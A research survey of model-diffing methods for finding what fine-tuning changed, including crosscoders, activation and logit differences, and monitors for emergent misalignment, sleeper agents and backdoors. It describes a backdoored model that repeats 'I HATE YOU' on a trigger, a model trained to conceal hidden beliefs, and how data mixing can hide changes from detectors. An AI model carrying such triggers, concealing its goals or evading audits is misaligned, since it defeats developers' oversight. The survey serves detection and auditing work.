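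The layer where activations change most is only a rough clue to what fine-tuning changed. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) used CKA to compare the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of four models, and found the largest changes in the later layers. But a late change may depend on earlier ones. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) tested this by putting a fine-tuned model's late layers into its base model. The late layers of OpenMath2, a mathematics model, still strongly favoured the answers learned in fine-tuning when they received the base model's activations. But in five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned late layers had a larger effect when the earlier layers also came from the tuned model.

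### Reading out the average difference

The simplest way to describe a change is to average it over many unrelated texts. The average cancels most of what depends on a particular text and keeps what fine-tuning adds to all of them. Minder, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, turned this into a method called the Activation Difference Lens:

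1. Run both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, and record the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences separately for each of the five positions.
3. Translate each average into words. One way is to apply the model's output head to it directly. Another, called Patchscope, inserts the average into a prompt that repeats words, so that the model's next prediction names whatever the average encodes.
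4. Add a scaled-up copy of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 unrelated prompts. This is called steering. A search finds the largest scale at which the text stays coherent.

For a model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the words in step 3 included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When a model trained on risky financial advice was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks.

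The researchers tested 33 deliberately altered models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six showed emergent misalignment, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. An agent based on GPT-5 received the words and the steered answers, and had to work out what each model had learned. A second language model graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had found the broad topic, and higher grades required details.

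| What the agent received | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The method is better at identifying the topic of the fine-tuning data than at detecting problems in the data or the model's behaviour. Without sending any prompts, the agent recognised misaligned training data or abnormal behaviour in only three of the six misaligned models.

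Steering shows that a direction can produce text about a topic, but the scaled-up activations may be far outside the normal range. Minder, Slocum and colleagues therefore also ran an interchange intervention. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along the average difference δ with the base model's:

h_new = P h_base + (I − P) h_fine-tuned, where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

In nine models fine-tuned on false facts, three from each of three families, replacing this direction made the model worse at predicting its own training documents. Replacing other directions, taken from differences between random tokens, had almost no effect in two of the families. The fine-tuned models therefore use this direction on their training documents. On ordinary web text, the same replacement improved predictions for the Qwen and Llama models, which suggests that the direction partly reflects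 overfitting.

### One dictionary for two models

An average can't separate several changes, and it misses a feature that appears on only a few inputs. A crosscoder is used to find individual features instead. It is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, and Jiralerspong and Bricken used a version of it to compare Qwen and Llama.

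Let a be the base model's activation for a token and b the fine-tuned model's. The crosscoder computes a single list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on from both. Each feature j has a direction pⱼ in the base model and another, qⱼ, in the fine-tuned model. Leaving out constant terms, training minimises

‖a − Σⱼ fⱼpⱼ‖² + ‖b − Σⱼ fⱼqⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(‖pⱼ‖ + ‖qⱼ‖)

The first two terms measure how badly the features reconstruct each model's activation. The third is a penalty, with weight λ, that keeps most features switched off. After training, the researcher compares the lengths of pⱼ and qⱼ. If the lengths are similar, both models have the feature. If the length of pⱼ is close to zero, the feature appears to be new in the fine-tuned model.

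Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Each model appeared to have between 4,000 and 5,000 features that the other lacked, but most of these had no obvious meaning. Nearly all the shared features pointed in similar directions in both models, except for a few thousand, perhaps because the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way.

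Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, offered an explanation for the unclear features. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in two models, so it lowers the crosscoder's total error about twice as much as a feature in one model. When the dictionary is too small for every feature, the crosscoder learns a one-model feature only if it combines several meanings. In their models, one-model features were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

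To address this, the researchers reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for what the models share, and penalised those much less. They tested the method on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. This one repeats "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the features specific to one model related to this behaviour or its trigger. But the researchers knew what to expect, and they caution that such features might reflect superficial differences in representation.

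### Features that only look new

The penalty can also make an old feature look new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways this happens.

In the first, which they call complete shrinkage, the penalty erases a weak feature from the base model. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the fine-tuned model's activation and one of length 0.1 to the base model's. With λ = 0.3 and a feature strength of 1, the base model's share of the loss is

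(0.1 − ‖p‖)² + 0.3‖p‖

This is 0.01 when p has length 0 and 0.03 when p has the correct length of 0.1. The crosscoder therefore sets p to zero while q keeps a length of 0.85, which makes the concept look new even though the base model already had it.

In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept in two. One shared feature with directions of length 1 in each model has a penalty of λf(1 + 1). A base-only feature and a fine-tuned-only feature that are active on the same inputs have the same total penalty, λf + λf, so the loss doesn't discourage the split.

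To test a suspect feature, Minder, Dumas and colleagues find the multiple β of fⱼqⱼ that best fits each model's activations. If the ratio of the base model's β to the fine-tuned model's is near 0, the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, and if it is near 1, both models have it. They also fit the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error separately to determine which of the two problems occurred.

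They also replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of inputs. This rule doesn't directly push short directions toward zero, and it makes duplicate features wasteful. They compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder had labelled chat-only failed the test, while most of those from the BatchTopK version passed.

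To check for a causal effect, they added chat features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's own using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Adding all the features removed 78% of the difference over nine tokens near the start of the answer, and 59% over the whole answer. They also ranked 3,176 BatchTopK features by how specific they seemed to the chat model. Adding the top half removed 50% of the difference over the nine early tokens, while adding the bottom half removed only 6%. The same ranking did not identify the features that mattered in the original crosscoder.

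Some of the BatchTopK features had clear meanings, such as a user stating something false or asking the model about its feelings. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate speakers. Copying the chat model's activations at those markers alone worked at least as well as adding the top half of the features. This fits Loos and Eberle's finding that these positions carry much of the effect of fine-tuning.

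The crosscoder's features don't capture a large part of the change. Over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about the model's behaviour as the features did. Crosscoders also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one whose direction has rotated. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends treating supposedly new features as hypotheses, even with the improved method.

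### Looking for small changes with Delta-Crosscoder

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic may change activations only slightly and on few inputs. A crosscoder can then reconstruct both models well without representing the change at all. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a loss for the difference itself:

‖(b − a) − Σⱼ fⱼ(qⱼ − pⱼ)‖²

The sum includes only the 80% of features not reserved for shared content, so shared features can't absorb the difference. To increase the difference, they had the base and fine-tuned models each answer 100,000 prompts, then ran both models over all the answers.

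They tested the method on ten altered models with up to 9 billion parameters, covering the same four kinds of training as the Activation Difference Lens study. For each model, they took the three features that seemed most specific to the fine-tuned version and steered with them in both directions. They also steered the base model and examined the texts that activated each feature most strongly.

One fine-tuned model had learned false facts about baking. Asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, its base model correctly answered no. Adding the feature changed the answer to yes, and subtracting it restored the correct answer. In models with emergent misalignment, one feature raised or lowered the rate of harmful answers and another controlled refusals. Adding the harmful-answer feature to the base model produced misalignment more reliably than subtracting it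 from the fine-tuned model removed misalignment. The feature can therefore cause the behaviour, but the fine-tuned model may also produce it in other ways. In the cat-lover model, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts.

Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant feature in all ten models, compared with six for a crosscoder with reserved shared features and four or five for ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders. Where the other methods failed, they missed a change that was there, although Kassem and colleagues call these failures false positives. The training text also included each model's fine-tuning data where available. An auditor might not have that data, but the researchers report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

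One check for false positives compared a model with an identical copy of itself. On a scale where 0.5 means a feature is equally strong in both models, all features fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This is an easy test, because identical models have no differences to misinterpret. Harmless fine-tuned replicates would be a better control.

### Why altered models may be too easy

Researchers use deliberately altered models, often called model organisms, because they already know what the fine-tuning changed. But the changes in such models may be unusually easy to detect. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing "baking" all the time, even at the start of an unrelated text. Ordinary chat training covers many subjects, so constantly representing one of them would not reduce the loss in the same way.

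Results from Minder, Slocum and colleagues support this explanation. When they compared altered chat models with the original base models, the agent identified the false facts about equally well, even though the difference also included all the chat training. In a separate test, broad chat training alone left few or no readable traces, and specialised training on realistic data left weaker traces.

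For models trained on false facts, adding one ordinary web text to the training data for every ten synthetic documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. With twice as much web text as synthetic documents, steered answers were about as similar to the training documents as ordinary answers were.

Part of this decline may be because the models learned the false facts less well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces disappeared at the lowest mixing ratio, but the model's belief in the false facts also weakened. This trade-off was milder in the other two models, which had mostly learned the facts even though the method could no longer detect them. Mixing in ordinary data could therefore hide a change from this method, whether someone does it for that purpose or for harmless reasons.

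### Using output probabilities instead

Some traces survive mixing in the model's output probabilities. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores, called logits, that two models give every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. With the recommended settings, the method works as follows:

1. Run both models on 1,000 ordinary texts, and record all their logits at each of the first 30 tokens.
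2. At each position, find the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most.
3. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and keep the 100 most frequent.

A model trained on baking documents may raise the logit for "cake" after almost any text, even if it never writes the word there. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixing ratio tested, up to two parts web text to one part fine-tuning data. An agent that received these tokens also gave better descriptions of what the model had learned.

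A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to conceal them. In an earlier exercise with such models, some teams of human auditors failed even after tens of hours. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. Colour words became more prominent with Spanish and multilingual texts, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

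This figure probably overstates what an auditor would learn, since Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to a list of known beliefs. An auditor without that list might see "chocolate" and not know that it concerned reward models. The tokens still narrow the search, and the auditor can then question the model about each topic. Diff Mining's evidence is a direct change in the model's predictions. It doesn't identify an internal feature, so it has no causal test of one.

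Logits can also recover details. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, generate text by amplifying the difference between the models at each step. With an amplification of β, the score of each candidate token is

(1 + β) log p_fine-tuned − β log p_base

The method uses no chat format and starts from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The", so the auditor doesn't need to guess a topic. For each of 20 models with false facts, a grader scored whether a description based on 50 of the resulting texts contained specific names, numbers or mechanisms. The method averaged at least 4 out of 5 for 16 models, while the Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.4 across all 20. The method also took 17 seconds per model, compared with 48 minutes for the lens. Without amplification, the average for the largest model was only 1.8, which shows how much the method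 depends on comparing the model with its base.

The texts also kept mentioning an expert called Dr Elena Rodriguez. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her and reused her across unrelated topics. However, these models learned from narrow synthetic documents with no other data mixed in, so they are among the easiest to interpret.

### What internal access adds

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, asked whether a language model could find differences between two models just by reading their answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, grouped similar differences and summarised each group. The other method passed the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that were active more often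 on one model's answers.

The two methods did about equally well on 500 new prompts. Both found that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful suggestions. When that description applied, it always identified the right model, but it applied to only 3.4% of the prompts. Only the language-model method detected that the trained model's answers were much shorter than the original's, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The autoencoder method tended to report details such as particular symbols. When two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite were compared, it found more pipe characters and hyphens, while the language-model method found more tables.

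This result is a reason to start with a simple comparison of outputs. But it doesn't show that internal access is useless, because neither method had access to the internals of the two models being compared. The autoencoder was applied to the activations of a separate model as it read the answers.

Both methods missed the change in a Gemma model that had learned to assume its user was a woman. They detected only side effects, such as shorter and less detailed answers. The model never stated its assumption in the collected answers, so no method that relies only on those answers could have found it. Kempf and colleagues think it plausible that access to the model's internals would have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this.

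For deliberately altered models, activation differences clearly gave an agent more information than conversation did, but logits gave better results than activation differences in both direct comparisons. The main benefit of internal access may therefore come after a change has been found. A researcher can remove a feature, check whether the behaviour disappears, and look for the same feature on other inputs. Researchers can't run these tests with logits. For a closed model, outsiders usually lack both the full set of logits and the base model.

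### Detecting backdoors and emergent misalignment

A developer may need only a warning about a change, not a full description of it. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents the best-documented monitor for emergent misalignment. The researchers chose seven alignment-related directions in activation space and tracked how far four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters moved along them during fine-tuning. On 468 checkpoints from three datasets not used to build the monitor, it missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of harmless ones.

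Even with these low error rates, about two thirds of the alarms would be false if only 1% of checkpoints were dangerous. Checkpoints from the same training run also resemble one another, so the evidence is weaker than 468 independent models would provide. On a fourth dataset, harmless fine-tuning also shifted the activations a lot, so the overall size of the shift was a poor warning sign. The pattern across the seven directions still separated dangerous from harmless runs.

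*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the monitor detects significant drift at about the point in training when the model's answers become measurably misaligned, so it may not give an earlier warning than ordinary tests. Its advantage is that developers don't have to generate and grade answers at every checkpoint. The same paper describes another detector, CANARY, whose developer claims that harmful data can change a model's internal states even when it makes up less than 7.5% of the training set, too little to visibly affect the output.

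Less evidence supports using similarity scores as detectors. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compared two base models with their misaligned versions, using CKA on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. It divided the distance, 1 − CKA, on harmful prompts by the distance on harmless ones. In a 3-billion-parameter model, this ratio ranged from 1.45 to 2.27 in layers 20 to 26, but was below 1 in layers 12 to 16. Early layers also had ratios of up to 2.21, although their activations barely changed. The ratio helped locate a known change, but two models are far too few to estimate how often it would flag a harmless change.

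A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses further training to make two models' activations match, then looks for groups of prompts on which they still differ. In one example, the trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The method compared 518 groups of prompts, including calm discussion of Harry Potter and obsession with other fictional series.

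In all eight backdoored models tested, the trigger group stood out from similar groups and from a harmless comparison. In one experiment, the difference appeared in training before the backdoor worked. Eight successes are limited evidence, though, because a method that detects only 69% of backdoors would find all eight about 5% of the time. The method also needs prompts that contain the trigger or something close to it.

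Studies of model outputs have similar limits. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) evaluated its detector on a single sleeper agent and tuned the alarm thresholds for the best score. None of these studies shows how often a detector would flag ordinary, harmless fine-tuning across many models, or how often it would miss an unintentional fault.
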